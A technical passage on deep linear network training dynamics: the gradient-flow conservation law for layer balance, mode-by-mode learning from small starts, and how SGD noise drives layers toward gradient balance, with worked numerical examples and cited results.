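This is easiest to see for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with vanishing steps. Gradient descent changes layer i by −η ∂L/∂W_i at each step. If the step size η goes to zero while the number of steps grows in proportion to 1/η, the steps merge into a smooth path that obeys

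dW_i/dt = −∂L/∂W_i,

where the time t is the number of steps multiplied by η.

### The conservation law

Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the end-to-end map M. For the squared loss, G = 2(M − V)Σx. By the chain rule,

dW_i/dt = −(W_D ... W_(i+1))^T G (W_(i−1) ... W_1)^T.

Multiply this equation by W_i^T from the right, and the corresponding equation for the next layer by W_(i+1)^T from the left. The right-hand sides become identical, so

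(dW_i/dt) W_i^T = W_(i+1)^T (dW_(i+1)/dt).

Adding the transpose to each side gives the time derivative of W_i W_i^T on the left and that of W_(i+1)^T W_(i+1) on the right. The matrix

K_i = W_(i+1)^T W_(i+1) − W_i W_i^T

therefore never changes. If it is zero at the start, the layers stay balanced throughout training. The derivation uses no property of G, so the law holds for any differentiable loss, for correlated inputs and for noisy labels.

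The law comes from the rescaling symmetry. The loss stays constant along the directions in which the symmetry moves the weights, so the gradient is perpendicular to them. For a hidden layer with six units, the symmetry has 36 dimensions, one for each entry of C, while the symmetric matrix K_i has 21 independent entries. The difference, 15, is the number of dimensions of the rotations of six units. When K_i is zero, only these rotations remain free, as under weight decay.

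Weight decay of strength λ makes K_i shrink in proportion to e^(−4λt). Finite steps and gradient noise also change K_i, as the next section explains.

### Small and large starts

In the scalar network with loss (1 − w1 w2)², the law leaves c = w1² − w2² constant. Training ends where w1 w2 = 1, and the two equations together give

w1² = (c + √(c² + 4))/2.

In each of the following starts, the first weight is twice the second:

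| Start (w1, w2) | w1² − w2² | End (w1, w2) | w1² + w2² at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.05) | 0.0075 | (1.002, 0.998) | 2.00 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.75 | (1.20, 0.83) | 2.14 |
| (2, 1) | 3 | (1.82, 0.55) | 3.61 |

The run with the smallest initial weights ends almost exactly at the balanced minimum. The run with the largest ends with a ratio of 3.3 between the weights, which is more unequal than at the beginning. Making the initial weights ten times smaller makes c a hundred times smaller, but the target fixes the size of the final product, so the initial imbalance becomes negligible compared with that product.

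For matrices, Wendin and Altafini show that if the norm of K_i is at most δ, the corresponding squared singular values of neighbouring layers differ by at most δ. Two nearly balanced layers that compute the running example V = [1 1; 2 −2] each have singular values of about 1.68 and 1.19. With δ = 0.01, each value differs between the layers by at most about 0.004.

The singular directions are less reliable, because they align only where the squared singular values within a layer are more than δ apart. In a simulation with δ = 0.04, Wendin and Altafini found near-alignment when the target's singular values were 1.5 apart. When the target's singular values came in pairs only 0.1 apart, the layers moved towards alignment as they learned the first of a pair and away from it as they learned the second.

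A large initialisation can almost completely determine the hidden representation. If the running example, with its correlated inputs, starts from W_1 = 10 Σx^(-1/2) and W_2 = 0, the hidden activity initially has variance 100 in every direction. At the end of training, the variances are 101.6 along the sum direction and 100.1 along the difference direction, so the hidden layer is still nearly white. If the same initial weights are multiplied by 0.001, the layers end up balanced, with variances of 12.7 and 2.83 along the same two directions. Both networks compute V exactly, and the first has a whitening first layer only because it was initialised with one.

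Wendin and Altafini saw a similar contrast in their network with 198 weights and 4 outputs. When the initial weights were small, each of the five weight matrices ended with four large singular values, one for each output direction, and the layers became more aligned. When the initial weights were large, training was orders of magnitude faster, but the layers showed no clear sign of aligning, and some had additional large singular values that were unnecessary for producing the output.

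### Balanced norms are a weaker condition

Most of the conservation law no longer holds when there are activation functions between the layers. For homogeneous activation functions such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (Du, Hu and Lee, 2018) shows that gradient flow still preserves, for each hidden unit, the squared norm of the incoming weights minus that of the outgoing weights. This part of the law remains because one can still multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing the network's output. The rest is lost because mixing units now generally changes the output.

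These differences are the diagonal entries of K_i, up to sign. Summing them shows that the differences between the squared norms of whole layers also stay constant. This holds for convolutional layers too, which reuse the same weights at many positions. The full matrix law applies to any two neighbouring layers with no activation function between them, even if the rest of the network is nonlinear.

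Du and colleagues point out that common random initialisations make the differences in norm small, but this doesn't make the layers balanced in the matrix sense. For example, two 100 × 100 layers with independent Gaussian weights of variance 1/100 have squared norms of about 100, which typically differ by about 2. However, K_i has a norm of about 14, as large as that of W_i W_i^T. The layers therefore have nearly equal norms, but their singular values and directions need not match. Near-balance of the whole matrix requires initial weights that are small compared with the final weights, or a deliberate construction.

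Du and colleagues studied balance because it helps to prove convergence. If one layer is tiny and the next is huge, a small change in the tiny layer changes the gradient drastically. Earlier proofs for two-layer matrix factorisation therefore added a penalty on the imbalance. Du and colleagues prove that gradient descent reaches a global minimum without the penalty if the step size shrinks somewhat faster than 1/√t.

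### Stronger directions are learned first

A balanced start determines where training ends, up to rotations of the hidden layers. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out the path training takes in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. They assume white inputs, so the input–output covariance V Σx equals V. A mode is a singular value of V together with its input and output directions. If the layers start aligned with one another and with these directions, the modes do not interact, and each behaves like a separate scalar network.

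For a mode of strength s in a two-layer network with weights a and b, the equations are, in suitable units of time,

da/dt = b(s − ab), db/dt = a(s − ab).

With a = b, the product u = ab obeys du/dt = 2u(s − u). This is the logistic equation, whose solution is an S-shaped curve. While u is small, it grows exponentially at the rate 2s. It reaches half its final value at the time

t = (1/2s) ln(s/u0 − 1),

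where u0 is its value at the start. The time is roughly inversely proportional to s, so strong modes emerge first.

The result extends to correlated inputs if the principal axes of the inputs coincide with the input directions of V. The running example satisfies this condition, since both sets of directions are the sum and the difference. The strength that sets the speed is then the singular value of V Σx, which is 12.7 for the sum and 2.83 for the difference. Starting from u0 = 0.001, the two directions are half learned at these times:

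| | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Final strength in M | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| Half learned, white inputs | 2.56 | 1.40 |
| Half learned, Σx = [5 4; 4 5] | 0.28 | 1.40 |

With white inputs, the network learns the difference first, and at time 1.40 the sum has reached only 4% of its final strength. With the correlated inputs, it learns the sum first, because these inputs vary much more along the sum direction. Under gradient flow from a small balanced start, the input covariance thus affects when the network learns each direction but not the layers it ends with.

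Saxe and colleagues checked the formula against simulations from small random starts, where the modes do compete. The curves agreed reasonably well, apart from a delay. However, Wendin and Altafini show that decoupled modes can emerge in a different order when their starting values differ. In the example with white inputs, the weaker mode overtakes the stronger one if its starting value is more than about 26 times as large.

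With D layers, the equation becomes

du/dt = D u^(2−2/D) (s − u).

With three or more layers, growth from a small start is slower than exponential, and the final rise is steeper. If u starts at 0.001, it takes about 10/s to move away from near zero with three layers, whereas with two layers it takes slightly under 4/s to become half learned. Learning plateaus again between one mode and the next, which Wendin and Altafini attribute to non-strict saddles. After learning the r strongest modes, a nearly balanced network has about r sizeable singular values in every layer, so with three or more layers it passes close to such a saddle.

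Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks with up to 100 layers to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, starting from decoupled modes and choosing the best step size for each depth. The number of training steps levelled off as depth increased. Learning time did not depend on depth when the initial weights were random orthogonal matrices, but it kept growing with depth when they were scaled Gaussian matrices.

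### When a balanced start reaches a global minimum

Training from a balanced start can still end at a saddle point. In the scalar network, the balanced start (0.1, −0.1) converges to the saddle at the origin, while (0.1, −0.05) converges to a point near (1, 1). *On Non-local Convergence Analysis of Deep Linear Networks* studies balanced starts in networks where at least one layer has a single neuron, and describes which paths end at saddle points. Paths that reach a global minimum converge at rates from polynomial to linear, where "linear" means that the loss shrinks by a constant factor per unit of time.

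Arora, Golowich and colleagues (2018), in *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, give conditions under which gradient descent with finite steps converges at a linear rate for any depth. They assume whitened data, and no hidden layer may be narrower than both the input and the output. There are two further conditions on the start:

- The layers are approximately balanced.
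- The end-to-end map is closer to V than any matrix of deficient rank. More precisely, ||M − V|| is at most the smallest singular value of V minus a positive margin c.

The second condition keeps the network away from the saddles. As long as the loss decreases, M stays within the same distance of V, so its smallest singular value stays above c. Because the layers are balanced, their singular values are the D-th roots of M's, so they stay above c^(1/D). No layer can therefore block the gradient, and the loss falls at a rate of at least c^(2(D−1)/D) times the squared norm of the gradient with respect to M, up to a constant. Arora and colleagues give examples in which training fails when either condition is violated.

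The second condition excludes the small initialisations that produce mode-by-mode learning, except when there is only one output. Near zero, M is about ||V|| away from the target, which exceeds the smallest singular value of V whenever V has more than one. With a single output these two values are equal, and a tiny random initialisation satisfies the condition if M points slightly towards V rather than away from it, which is why Arora and colleagues obtain a probability close to one half.

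The constants are also far from practice. For three layers, the target V = [1 1; 2 −2] with white inputs and c = 0.5, the theorem requires a start within 0.91 of V, an imbalance of at most 8 × 10^(−6) and a step size of at most 3 × 10^(−9). It then guarantees that the loss falls by a factor of 2.7 about every billion steps. Ordinary training of such a network is much faster, so the theorem is useful mainly for the mechanism it describes.

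### Alignment with one output and with several

Balanced layers are always aligned, but alignment can also be studied without balance. *On Alignment in Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Radhakrishnan, Nichani and colleagues, 2020) starts from a result by Ji and Telgarsky (2019) on single-output linear networks that separate two classes. If a linear map can separate the classes perfectly, gradient descent makes each layer, divided by its norm, approach a matrix of rank one, and neighbouring layers become aligned. The end-to-end map approaches the direction that separates the classes with the widest margin.

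The conservation law explains why the layers align under cross-entropy. On separable data, the weights grow without bound while the matrices K_i stay constant. The last layer is a single row, so W_D^T W_D has rank one. W_(D−1) W_(D−1)^T differs from it only by a constant matrix, which becomes negligible as the weights grow. Layer D − 1 therefore also approaches rank one, with its output direction along the last layer's row, and the same argument applies to each earlier layer. Under squared loss the weights stay finite, so any initial imbalance still affects the final weights.

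For several outputs, Radhakrishnan and colleagues ask whether layers that start aligned can remain so. Their definition of invariant alignment has an additional requirement: the singular directions of the middle layers must stay fixed throughout training, as must those on the inner sides of the first and last layers. Training must also reach zero error. For squared loss and at least three square layers, they prove that some start achieves this if and only if there are orthogonal matrices P and R for which

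P^T (Y X^T) R and R^T (X X^T) R

are both diagonal, where the columns of X and Y are the inputs and targets. If the inputs span all dimensions and Y = V X, this means that Σx and V^T V have the same eigenvectors. The principal axes of the inputs must be the directions that the target map treats separately.

White inputs always satisfy the condition, because every direction is a principal axis of white data. Autoencoding, where the targets are the inputs, and the running example also satisfy it, but most datasets do not. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers from aligned starts on random regression data and on 256 MNIST images, and the layers lost alignment in both cases. In a network with one output, layers that all start with rank one have only one active direction, so they can remain aligned whatever the data, while the input direction of the first layer turns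 towards the solution.

The negative result is compatible with the conservation law, by which balanced layers stay balanced and hence aligned on every dataset, because the negative result also requires the directions to stay fixed. For example, suppose the inputs again have Σx = [5 4; 4 5], but the target is V = [1 0; 0 2], whose input directions are the coordinate axes. If three layers start as the same small multiple of the identity, they are balanced, so under gradient flow neighbouring layers are aligned at every moment. Early in training, the first layer stretches inputs most along (2, 3), the leading eigenvector of the symmetric part of V Σx = [5 4; 8 10]. Once the network has learned V, balance requires W_1^T W_1 = (V^T V)^(1/3), so the first layer stretches inputs most along (0, 1), 34 degrees from the earlier direction. By the proof of Radhakrishnan and colleagues, fixed directions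 in the middle layer would also have fixed the first layer's direction, so the middle layer must have turned as well. The layers stay aligned with each other, but they violate the definition because their directions change.

A proof by Wendin and Altafini shows why the layers of an unbalanced network usually cannot stay aligned while their shared directions turn. If two layers are aligned, their shared directions are eigenvectors of K_i, which is constant. When K_i has distinct eigenvalues, its eigenvectors are unique, so the shared directions cannot turn. If fitting the data requires the layers to turn, they lose their alignment. If K_i is zero or any other multiple of the identity, every direction is an eigenvector and the layers can turn freely. Exact balance, where K_i is zero, is therefore sufficient but slightly stronger than necessary.

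Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove a stronger negative result for convolutional networks. An aligned network generally cannot fit the data when its filters have few adjustable weights relative to the image size and there are enough examples. For example, an aligned linear autoencoder with 3 × 3 filters cannot reproduce a generic set of 16 or more 4 × 4-pixel images unless every layer only rescales the image.

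### Whitened data and learned whitening

Saxe et al. and Arora et al. assume that the inputs are white, either because they were whitened before training or because they happen to be white. Any whitening takes place outside the network, and training amounts to factorising V.

A first layer that learned whitening would turn correlated inputs into white ones. Gradient flow from a small start does not generally produce such a layer, because it ends with balanced layers. If we whiten the data of the two-layer running example first, the network has to learn V Σx^(1/2) = [3 3; 2 −2] instead. Its balanced hidden layer then has variances of 4.24 and 2.83, so the first layer makes the white inputs less white.

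Wendin and Altafini simplify the loss by treating W_1 Σx^(1/2) as the first layer, but this substitution changes the gradient flow, just as it changes the effect of weight decay. The flow preserves W_2^T W_2 − W_1 W_1^T on the original inputs and W_2^T W_2 − W_1 Σx W_1^T on whitened inputs, where W_1 is still the layer that acts on the original inputs. Small initial weights therefore lead to different factorisations of the same map in the two cases, and theorems about balance or learning speed on white data do not automatically apply to the raw data.

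## How the noise of SGD chooses among the minima

Gradient flow conserves the matrix K_i = W_(i+1)^T W_(i+1) − W_i W_i^T, but SGD changes it, because SGD takes steps of finite size η and computes each gradient from a minibatch of B random examples. Under SGD, K_i drifts towards a value that depends on the data instead of the initialization.

### Replacing finite steps with a modified loss

Write θ for all the weights together, g for the gradient of the loss at θ and H for its Hessian. One step of gradient descent ends at θ − ηg. Gradient flow that runs for a time η ends at

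θ − ηg + (η²/2) H g,

up to terms of order η³, because the gradient changes along the way. A flow can follow the discrete steps more closely if it descends a slightly different loss, L + (η/4)||g||². The extra term has the gradient (η/2) H g. Over a time η, this moves the weights by −(η²/2) H g, which cancels the discrepancy.

For the loss w² and η = 0.1, one step of gradient descent takes w from 1 to 0.8. Gradient flow reaches 0.819 in the same time, and gradient flow on the modified loss, 1.1 w², reaches 0.803.

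Barrett and Dherin (2021) derived this correction for full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the data at every step. Smith and colleagues (2021) derived a related one for SGD that goes through a finite dataset in random order. Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, apply the calculation to each minibatch separately and average the results, as Ziyin and colleagues did in *Neural Thermodynamics*. The outcome is

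F = L + (η/4) E||g_B||²,

where g_B is the gradient on a minibatch. The average E||g_B||² is the gradient fluctuation, and it has two parts:

E||g_B||² = ||g||² + (1/B) E||g_1 − g||²,

where g_1 is the gradient for a single example. The term ||g||² is the correction for full-batch descent, and the rest comes from the noise. At a minimum g is zero, so only the noise contributes, and F exceeds L by (η/4B) E||g_1||².

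When η is very small, minimizing F means first minimizing L, then choosing a minimum of L with the least gradient fluctuation. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues point out in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) that this makes SGD sensitive to the noise covariance Σε. By contrast, gradient flow and full-batch descent on the expected loss depend on the labels only through their average for each input.

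Some evidence for the penalty on gradients also comes from practical networks. When Ziyin and colleagues trained a ResNet18 image classifier on CIFAR-10 and cut the step size after 100 epochs, the gradients became larger. The modified loss predicts this because a smaller η weakens the penalty in F, but the increase in a single training run could have other causes.

F contains only the first correction in η. The next one, of order η², also favours flatter regions. Averaging over minibatches is a further approximation. If the minibatches are independent, the average SGD step is exactly −ηg, which is zero at a minimum of the loss, whereas a flow on F generally keeps moving there. SGD instead drifts over many steps, as the noise pushes the weights away from the minima of the loss and the gradient pulls them back. Arditi and colleagues have no proof that SGD converges to the minima of F, so they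 treat those minima as predictions to test.

### The change in K_i at each step

No approximation is necessary for K_i itself. Let G_i and G_(i+1) be the minibatch gradients for two neighbouring layers. Substituting one SGD step into the definition of K_i changes it by exactly

η² (G_(i+1)^T G_(i+1) − G_i G_i^T).

The terms of order η cancel on every minibatch, for the same reason that gradient flow conserves K_i. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2024) derives this formula for a general class of symmetries. A flow on F for a time η changes K_i by the average of the same expression, so the modified loss gives the right drift for K_i even though the averaging is approximate.

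With one weight per layer and gradients g1 and g2, each step changes w1² − w2² by η²(g1² − g2²), by the formula. Random steps tend to increase the size of a weight even if they average to zero, as a random walk tends to move away from its starting point. The weight with the noisier gradient therefore grows relative to the other.

The noise of SGD corrects an imbalance between the weights. At a minimum of the scalar network, with unit-variance inputs and label noise of variance σ², g1² averages 4σ²w2² and g2² averages 4σ²w1², so each weight's gradient noise depends on the size of the other weight. At the minimum (2, 0.5), the gradient noise has 16 times as much variance for w2 as for w1, so w2 grows relative to w1 until they are equal.

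The difference w1² − w2² shrinks on average by a fraction 4η²σ²/B per step. With η = 0.01, B = 1 and σ² = 1, it halves about every 1,700 steps. Near the minimum, the error 1 − w1w2 halves in about 17 steps or fewer. Arditi and colleagues ran SGD with these settings from four starting points. Each run quickly reached the hyperbola w1w2 = 1 and then drifted slowly along it to (1, 1) or (−1, −1).

The same calculation works for a network with one input, one output and many hidden units. With input weights w and output weights u, the matrix with entries u_k u_l − w_k w_l decays exponentially as long as there is gradient noise, so u ends up equal to w or −w. As Ziyin and colleagues note in the 2024 paper, all hidden units then contribute to the output with the same sign. Gradient flow would preserve any initial difference in sign between them.

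### Why there is only one balance point

For matrices, take a minimum and apply the rescaling symmetry to two neighbouring layers, replacing W_i by C W_i and W_(i+1) by W_(i+1) C^(-1). The loss stays the same on every example, so the chain rule determines the new gradients:

G_i becomes (C^(-1))^T G_i, and G_(i+1) becomes G_(i+1) C^T.

The gradients scale inversely with the weights. If C doubles the weights of layer i, it halves that layer's gradient and doubles the gradient of layer i+1. The gradients of all other layers stay the same.

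Write P for the average of G_i G_i^T and Q for the average of G_(i+1)^T G_(i+1) before the rescaling. The two layers' contribution to the gradient fluctuation after it is

tr[Z^(-1) P] + tr[Z Q], where Z = C^T C.

One term decreases as Z grows and the other increases. If P and Q are invertible, the sum is strictly convex in Z and tends to infinity as Z approaches a singular matrix or grows without bound, so it has exactly one minimum. Z determines C up to a rotation of the hidden layer, and such a rotation doesn't affect the gradient fluctuation.

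Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, find the condition for the minimum by setting C = e^(tA), where A is a symmetric matrix. The derivative at t = 0 is 2 tr[A(Q − P)], which vanishes for every A only if P = Q:

E[G_i G_i^T] = E[G_(i+1)^T G_(i+1)].

This is gradient balance, which is also the condition under which the average change in K_i is zero. The 2024 paper proves, for each such one-parameter family of rescalings, that the drift always points towards the balance point, which is unique unless the drift vanishes for the whole family. The proof that training converges there requires further assumptions about how much the balance point moves during training.

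### The balance point of a two-layer network

At a minimum of a two-layer network, the prediction error on each example is just its label noise ε. Up to a common sign, the single-example gradients are

G_1 = 2 W_2^T ε x^T and G_2 = 2 ε (W_1 x)^T.

Since ε and x are independent, the averages of G_1 G_1^T and G_2^T G_2 are 4 Tr Σx · W_2^T Σε W_2 and 4 Tr Σε · W_1 Σx W_1^T. Gradient balance becomes

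W_1 Σx W_1^T / Tr Σx = W_2^T Σε W_2 / Tr Σε.

The left-hand side is the covariance of the hidden activity, divided by the total input variance. The right-hand side measures how strongly label noise reaches the hidden layer when errors propagate back through the last layer, divided by the total noise variance. Weight decay instead produces balanced layers, or norm balance, a condition that involves neither the input covariance nor the noise covariance.

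In the running example, Tr Σx = 10 and Tr Σε = 2. One solution, with rounded entries, is

W_1 = [0.73 0.73; 1.78 −1.78], W_2 = [1.38 0; 0 1.12],

and the others differ from it only by a rotation of the hidden layer. The table compares it with other factorisations of the same map, for single-example gradients:

| Factorisation | Gradient noise, layer 1 | Gradient noise, layer 2 | Gradient fluctuation |
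|---|---|---|---|
| W_1 = V, W_2 = identity | 80 | 208 | 288 |
| W_1 = identity, W_2 = V | 400 | 80 | 480 |
| W_1 = Σx^(-1/2), W_2 = V Σx^(1/2) | 1,040 | 16 | 1,056 |
| Least norm (weight decay) | 170 | 124 | 294 |
| Gradient balance (SGD) | 126.5 | 126.5 | 253 |

The hidden variances along the sum and difference directions are 9.5 and 6.3 under gradient balance, compared with 12.7 and 2.8 for the least-norm factorisation. SGD thus brings this hidden layer much closer to white than weight decay does, but does not fully whiten it.

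### Weight decay pulls the solution towards equal norms

Weight decay of strength λ adds its own preference among the factorisations. Setting the derivative of F plus the penalty to zero along the rescaling symmetry gives

η E[G_(i+1)^T G_(i+1) − G_i G_i^T] = 4λ (W_(i+1)^T W_(i+1) − W_i W_i^T).

In *Neural Thermodynamics*, Ziyin and colleagues prove this for any local minimum of the modified loss with weight decay. With both finite steps and weight decay, the solution generally lies between gradient balance and norm balance. The left-hand side is proportional to η/B at a minimum, so smaller steps or larger batches bring the solution closer to equal norms at the same λ. In the running example, the squared norms of the two layers are 7.4 and 3.2 at gradient balance, and both approach 4.24 as weight decay comes to dominate.

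### Experiments with two layers

In 2024, Ziyin and colleagues tested the two-layer condition on a network with 30 inputs, 40 hidden units and 30 outputs. The inputs were white, and the targets were the inputs plus independent noise. During SGD training, they tracked ten entries of the difference between the two sides of the balance condition. All ten moved close to zero and then fluctuated slightly around it. In further runs, they varied the noise covariance but kept the same starting weights. SGD reached the predicted solutions, whereas gradient descent reached solutions that differed from SGD's by more than an order of magnitude.

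A second set of experiments used 100 inputs, half with variance φ and half with variance 2 − φ. The network again had to reproduce its inputs, with equal noise on all outputs. The defaults were a step size of 0.1 and a batch size of 100. SGD approached the predicted solution across a range of step sizes, batch sizes and dimensions.

The two layers had equal norms only at φ = 1, where the inputs are isotropic, with the same variance in every direction. For φ = 0.2, the balance condition gives squared norms of 149 for the first layer and 89 for the last, because the first layer amplifies the inputs that vary little. In general, isotropic inputs do not guarantee equal norms. If the noise is also isotropic, the condition reduces to W_1 W_1^T/d_x = W_2^T W_2/d_y, where d_x and d_y are the numbers of inputs and outputs, so the norms are equal only if d_x = d_y.

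Adding weight decay of 10^(−4) hardly changed the SGD solutions, while gradient descent with weight decay always ended with equal norms. A small systematic gap between SGD and the prediction remained, but it shrank as the step size η decreased, as expected of an approximation for small η.

Arditi and colleagues tested the singular values directly by training two-layer linear networks to copy 16 white inputs from noisy labels. If the noise variances λ_1 to λ_16 average 1, the balance condition reduces to W_1^T W_1 = Σε^(1/2). The singular values of the first layer are then the fourth roots of the noise variances, and those of the last layer are their reciprocals. For an output with 16 times the average noise, the first layer therefore doubles the signal and the last layer halves it. Over five runs with a step size of 0.005 and batches of 16, the learned singular values closely followed this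 rule.

The networks have residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, so a layer computes (I + W)x. With every W set to zero, the network copies its input perfectly, and weight decay on W favours this solution. With unequal noise, however, weight decay moved the singular values of I + W only part of the way towards 1, as the combined condition predicts. With equal noise, both layers became nearly orthogonal, and adding weight decay selected the identity from among the orthogonal matrices.

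SGD's choice of minimum also depends on how the weights parameterize the map. When Arditi and colleagues wrote each W as a product of two trainable matrices AB, SGD shrank AB towards zero without any weight decay. The gradient of each factor contains the other factor, so the gradient noise disappears when both are zero, and this solution has the least fluctuation. When they trained W directly in networks that started from the same map, W did not shrink to zero.

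These results support the prediction well, but mostly for data in which the relevant covariances have the same principal axes. When Arditi and colleagues used covariances with different axes, which do not commute, the learned first layers deviated from the prediction. They do not yet know in general when minimizing F accurately describes the outcome of SGD.

### What the selection requires

This selection among the minima requires labels with noise that the network cannot fit. If a network fits every training example exactly, every single-example gradient is zero at all these minima, so K_i stops changing. Gradient noise can still move K_i before training reaches such a minimum. In the 2024 paper, Ziyin and colleagues consider exact fits irrelevant for large language models, because the available text far exceeds the size of the models. This argument is weaker for a network that trains repeatedly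 on a small dataset and can memorise it.

Training must also last long enough. In gradient-flow time, the drift's rate is proportional to η/B, so it needs a number of steps proportional to B/η². In the scalar example, increasing the batch size from 1 to 64 raises the halving time from 1,700 steps to about 110,000. Arditi and colleagues trained for up to two million steps. If η/B is large, the layers come close to balance early and stay there while the loss falls, but if it is small, most of the drift happens after the loss has stopped improving. Very unequal label noise slows the drift further. Xu and colleagues attribute a plateau in their results at high noise imbalance to runs that ended too soon.

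Finally, the steps must be small enough for the first correction to dominate. The derivation assumes fairly stable training. This assumption fails when the curvature at a minimum exceeds about 2/η, because gradient descent then overshoots further at every step. In a one-parameter example from *Stochastic learning flow* (2026), small steps lead gradient descent into a sharp local minimum, while larger steps carry it out to a broader minimum with lower loss. An expansion around small η does not describe such jumps.

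### Whether full-batch gradient descent has the same preference

Papers seem to disagree about whether the noise is essential. The 2024 paper states that its result on the balance point also holds for full-batch gradient descent with finite steps, and fails only for gradient flow. The real cause could then be the finite step. Ziyin and colleagues add that, in practice, models reach the balance point much more easily with SGD. Xu and colleagues (2026), however, state that the bias vanishes for full-batch descent at any global minimum.

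The formula for the change in K_i reconciles the two statements. It also holds for full-batch gradients, so each finite step changes K_i. But each small step also lowers the loss by about η||g||², so the changes in K_i add up to at most about η times the total fall in the loss. In the scalar network, gradient descent from (2, 1) with η = 0.05 reduces w1² − w2² from 3 to 2.96 and then stops, far from the balanced value of zero. At the minimum the full gradient is zero for every factorisation, so none is better than another. This is the exceptional case in which the 2024 theorem does not guarantee a unique balance point.

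With SGD and noisy labels, the gradients never vanish, and the small changes accumulate throughout training. The drift therefore requires a finite step, but at a minimum of the loss the step has an effect only when there is noise. Xu and colleagues confirmed this by switching from SGD to full-batch descent partway through training a linear network with unequal label noise. The curvature of the loss had been rising as the weights drifted along the valley, but stopped rising after the switch.

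### Noise before the network reaches a minimum

The noise also acts while the network is still learning the end-to-end map. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) examines how it affects mode-by-mode learning from small initial weights. The paper approximates SGD by a stochastic differential equation, a gradient flow with continuous random noise, and assumes white inputs and layers that remain balanced and aligned.

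Each mode then evolves separately. For a mode with target strength s and current strength u, in a network with D layers and label noise of variance σ², the variance that the noise adds to u per unit of time is proportional to

(η/B) D² (2(s − u)² + σ²) u^(4−4/D).

Without label noise, the SGD noise is small at the beginning, when u is small, and zero at the end, when u = s. It peaks while the network is learning the mode, at half the mode's final strength with two layers and at 60% with four. With weak label noise, it still peaks before the mode reaches full strength. If σ² exceeds s²/4 in a two-layer network, the SGD noise instead increases until the mode reaches full strength.

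Corlouer and colleagues trained networks of two and four layers, with 12 units each, on a target with strengths 1, 0.7 and 0.4. The noise along each mode peaked before the network had fully learned that mode, even though the layers were not exactly balanced or aligned. SGD learned the modes in the same order as gradient descent, strongest first, but took longer. A simulation of the stochastic equation reproduced this order but not the timing. It learned all the modes in 30 units of time, whereas SGD needed 200.

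Without label noise, the strongest mode settled exactly at its target strength, as under gradient flow. With label noise, it fluctuated around the target with a variance that is, in theory, proportional to η/B. Corlouer and colleagues conclude that the noise does not fundamentally change how the network learns the map. But their analysis cannot detect the slower drift between factorisations, because they assume balanced layers, which fixes K_i at zero throughout.

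## The solution SGD selects: a whitening first layer, rotations in the middle and a special last layer

In a two-layer network, gradient balance matches the hidden activity to the label noise backpropagated through the last layer. In a deeper network, a similar condition holds at each hidden layer when the gradient fluctuation is smallest. Because the layers must also multiply to V, these conditions determine every layer up to rotations of the hidden units. In the solution that Ziyin and colleagues derive in an appendix of *Neural Thermodynamics*, only the first and last layers do more than rotate and rescale the signal.

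### The formula and its assumptions

Let d be the number of non-zero singular values of V' = Σε^(1/2) V Σx^(1/2) = L S R. Dropping the zeros makes S a d × d diagonal matrix and leaves L with d columns and R with d rows. The layers are

W_1 = U_1 Σ_1 R Σx^(-1/2),

W_i = c U_i U_(i−1)^T for i = 2, ..., D − 1,

W_D = Σε^(-1/2) L Σ_D U_(D−1)^T.

Each U_i can be any matrix with d orthonormal columns. It places d signals in hidden layer i without changing their lengths or the angles between them. After some simplification, the constants in the theorem are

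c = (Tr S)^(1/D) / (Tr Σx · Tr Σε)^(1/(2D)),

Σ_1 = c (Tr Σx / Tr S)^(1/2) S^(1/2),

Σ_D = c (Tr Σε / Tr S)^(1/2) S^(1/2).

In the product of the layers, the U_i cancel and the scale factors combine to S. This leaves Σε^(-1/2) L S R Σx^(-1/2), which is V.

The middle layers are isometries scaled by the factor c. Transposing the formula for the last layer, W_D, and swapping the label noise and the inputs gives the formula for the first layer, W_1.

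The theorem assumes that the data follow y = V x + ε, with noise ε independent of the input. It also assumes that every hidden layer has at least d units and that there is no weight decay. SGD enters only through the modified loss F, in the limit of a small step size η. The batch size multiplies the gradient fluctuation at every global minimum by the same constant, so it doesn't affect the solution.

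Ziyin and Chuang point out that the proof's most important assumption is that the errors are independent of the input. This assumption fails if the true relation between inputs and targets is nonlinear, because the best linear map then makes errors that depend on the input. It also fails if a hidden layer has fewer than d units, because the network then cannot predict all of V x, and the part it misses becomes an error, which also depends on the input.

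Σx and Σε must be invertible as well. Suppose V, Σx and Σε are diagonal and the noise on one output shrinks towards zero. The first layer then passes on less and less of the corresponding signal, and the last layer amplifies it more and more. When the noise is exactly zero, no finite weights achieve the minimum fluctuation.

### Signals going forward and noise going backward

The derivation needs two covariance matrices for each layer. Let Φ_i be the covariance of the activity in layer i, and let Ψ_i be the covariance of the label noise after it has travelled back from the output to layer i:

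Φ_i = (W_i ... W_1) Σx (W_i ... W_1)^T,

Ψ_i = (W_D ... W_(i+1))^T Σε (W_D ... W_(i+1)).

At the two ends, Φ_0 = Σx and Ψ_D = Σε.

As with two layers, the prediction errors at a global minimum are the label noise, so the gradient for layer i is, up to a factor of ±2, the noise that comes back to the layer's output times the transpose of the activity that enters the layer. The two are independent, which gives

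E[G_i G_i^T] = 4 Tr Φ_(i−1) · Ψ_i,

E[G_(i+1)^T G_(i+1)] = 4 Tr Ψ_(i+1) · Φ_i.

Gradient balance makes the two averages equal. At every hidden layer, therefore,

Φ_i = α_i Ψ_i, with α_i = Tr Φ_(i−1) / Tr Ψ_(i+1).

The activity and the returning noise have proportional covariances. With D = 2 and i = 1, this is the two-layer condition from the previous section.

### Why the middle layers treat all directions alike

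A middle layer has a hidden layer on each side, so it must satisfy the condition both before and after it. Passing through layer i changes the forward covariance to Φ_i = W_i Φ_(i−1) W_i^T. In the other direction, the noise covariance becomes Ψ_(i−1) = W_i^T Ψ_i W_i. Substituting the balance condition on both sides gives

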